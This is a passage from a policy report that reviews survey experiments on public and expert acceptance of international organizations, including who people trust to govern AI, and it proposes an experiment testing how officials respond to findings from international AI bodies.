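Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May...*, tested whether citizens object when their government loses its veto. They surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries, modeled on the UN climate talks. The survey randomly varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and whether its decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. Respondents then said whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should keep making decisions.

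Neither change had a clear effect on average. Respondents generally understood what they read, since they recognized that automatic implementation left their country with less control. About a fifth of the Americans and 15 percent of the Germans got at least one of three comprehension questions wrong on the second try, but excluding them did not change the result.

The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real loss of support, though. The version that best protected national control had consensus and a vote in the legislature, while the one that protected it least had majority voting and automatic implementation. From the first version to the second, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in Germans' probability of agreeing that the conference served an important role runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 3. For Americans it runs from a fall of 5 points to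 a rise of 13.

People who considered the conference democratic and effective also considered it more legitimate, whichever version they had read. This finding is only a correlation. Anderson and colleagues also criticize the usual practice of measuring legitimacy by confidence, because someone can be confident that an institution will do its job without thinking it has the right to do it.

*Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) did find that an organization's extensive authority over member states lowers confidence in it. The two results are compatible if people care little about voting rules but do care how much power an organization has. In that case, bodies that only publish assessments have an advantage, because they have little power.

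There is no sign that citizens generally want to move away from universal organizations. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) found widespread support in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. People's support for a given reform depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence, so people in countries that run a small body may well think better of it than people in countries it leaves out.

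### Who should govern AI

In the largest experiment on AI governance, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international.

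Respondents cared most about a proposal's aim, choosing proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They also preferred international to national rules, but only by about 51.5 percent to 48.5. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two leading AI powers. It was strongest for rules on AI in warfare, which the General Assembly excluded from the UN panel's mandate.

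About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were, if anything, slightly clearer among those who passed. A more serious limit for this report is that the experiment did not distinguish between the UN, the G7 and ten national institutes, any of which could count as "international".

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common single answer was "None of the above". Among those who named a kind of organization, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Each was chosen more often than the US government, even though 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

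Sargent and colleagues estimate that each extra point of importance a respondent gave to monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "None of the above" by about 23 percent. The equivalent figure for the US government was about 12 percent.

Experts do well in polls about trust in managing AI. According to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), 50 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to manage AI, compared with 44 percent for Microsoft, 41 percent for intergovernmental research organizations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, and 30 percent for the civilian US government. Microsoft's result suggests that distance from government did not fully explain people's confidence. A later poll in *AI Governance*, from the American policy group Fathom,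 put trust in independent experts at 71 percent, in technology companies at 61 percent and in elected officials at 37 percent.

The wording probably favors the experts, since "independent" and "expert" are both positive words. The UN's AI panel consists of independent experts whom governments appointed, so it is also unclear which figure would apply to it.

### What specialists expect of different designs

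Sommerer, Verhaegen and Dijkstra (2026) studied which designs experts think help an organization cope with trouble, a separate question from whether people think it legitimate. In *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs' Ability to Deal with Challenges*, they showed 763 experts pairs of fictional organizations with randomly varied features and asked how likely each was to survive and carry out its mandate when it faced policy gridlock, the withdrawal of a member state or a shortage of resources.

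Whether states comply with the organization's decisions mattered most overall. That is close to true by definition, because an organization whose members do as they have agreed is already carrying out much of its mandate. The other results depended on the problem the organization faced. Quick reactions helped particularly when resources were short, while policy initiatives by the organization's own leaders helped most to break gridlock.

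The result on gridlock supports the idea that independent staff can get around deadlocked governments. It is in tension with the study of 30 IGOs that Sommerer co-wrote in 2021, in which independent agenda-setting was associated with slower growth in decisions. Both could be right, since the experts were asked only about a deadlock, but the earlier evidence is firmer because it comes from records rather than opinions.

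*Robust Effective and Democratic Global Governance* (2025), a report on the same survey, adds that the experts rated few of 110 real organizations as effective, robust and democratic at once. They also expected informal institutions and regional organizations to serve as alternatives to formal intergovernmental organizations.

### The people whose acceptance matters

Regulators, company staff and engineers decide whether to use an AI assessment, and citizens rarely do. Similarly, network operators gave ICANN its authority by using its list, and it was government delegates who received the 1995 biodiversity assessment coolly. Public opinion matters indirectly, by making it easier or harder for a government to follow an international body.

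Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2022), in *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance*, compared two coordinated surveys and found that elites on average regard international organizations as more legitimate than citizens do. On AI, Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored governments over firms more strongly than others did, but did not differ from others in their preference between national and international rules. However, these respondents are well-off citizens, few of whom will have to decide what to do with a report from the UN panel.

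Most respondents also know little about the bodies they rate. In a study of attitudes to private organizations that set environmental standards, Fabian Neuner gave respondents information about such organizations to make sure they were aware of them. The UN's AI panel and the network of AI safety institutes are probably just as obscure. Answers about unfamiliar bodies may mostly reflect what respondents have just read about them.

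Dellmuth and colleagues used only favorable descriptions, but in real disputes people also hear criticism. The researchers note that people respond more strongly to negative information. An attack by a major government, like the American one on the UN panel, could therefore reduce confidence in a body more than a favorable description raises it.

### An experiment on AI bodies

A direct test would show the same finding to people who could act on it, and vary only what they learn about the body behind it. Researchers could recruit AI regulators, safety staff at companies and engineers who write technical standards. All of them would read the same page, reporting for instance that a common safeguard fails against one type of attack a third of the time. Chance would decide four details:

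- whether the UN General Assembly or a group of ten governments founded the body;
- whether governments approved the text line by line or the scientists approved it alone;
- whether the finding took three months or two years to appear;
- whether the page mentions another international body that reached the opposite conclusion.

Respondents would then say whether they would change a rule or product, ask for more evidence, or wait for someone else. Their answers would show whether line-by-line approval makes officials more willing to act, and whether that is worth a 21-month delay. If mentioning a rival finding made respondents less willing to act on either body's work, that would be direct evidence of dilution.

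If 40 percent of respondents in the test would act on a text approved by scientists and 50 percent on one approved by governments, researchers would need about 770 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same people could serve for all four comparisons. Testing whether a rival finding hurts a small body more than a UN one, by a similar margin, would require roughly four times as many. Recruiting 3,000 people who work on AI rules would be hard, although researchers have already surveyed policy units in national ministries in 121 countries about the authority of international bureaucracies.

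Officials may still act differently from how they say they would. The UN panel could check this by sending its next brief, with an offer to discuss it, to a random half of the world's AI regulators and counting how many in each half cite it within a year. That would show whether direct contact increases uptake, but not whether the regulators cared who had founded the panel.
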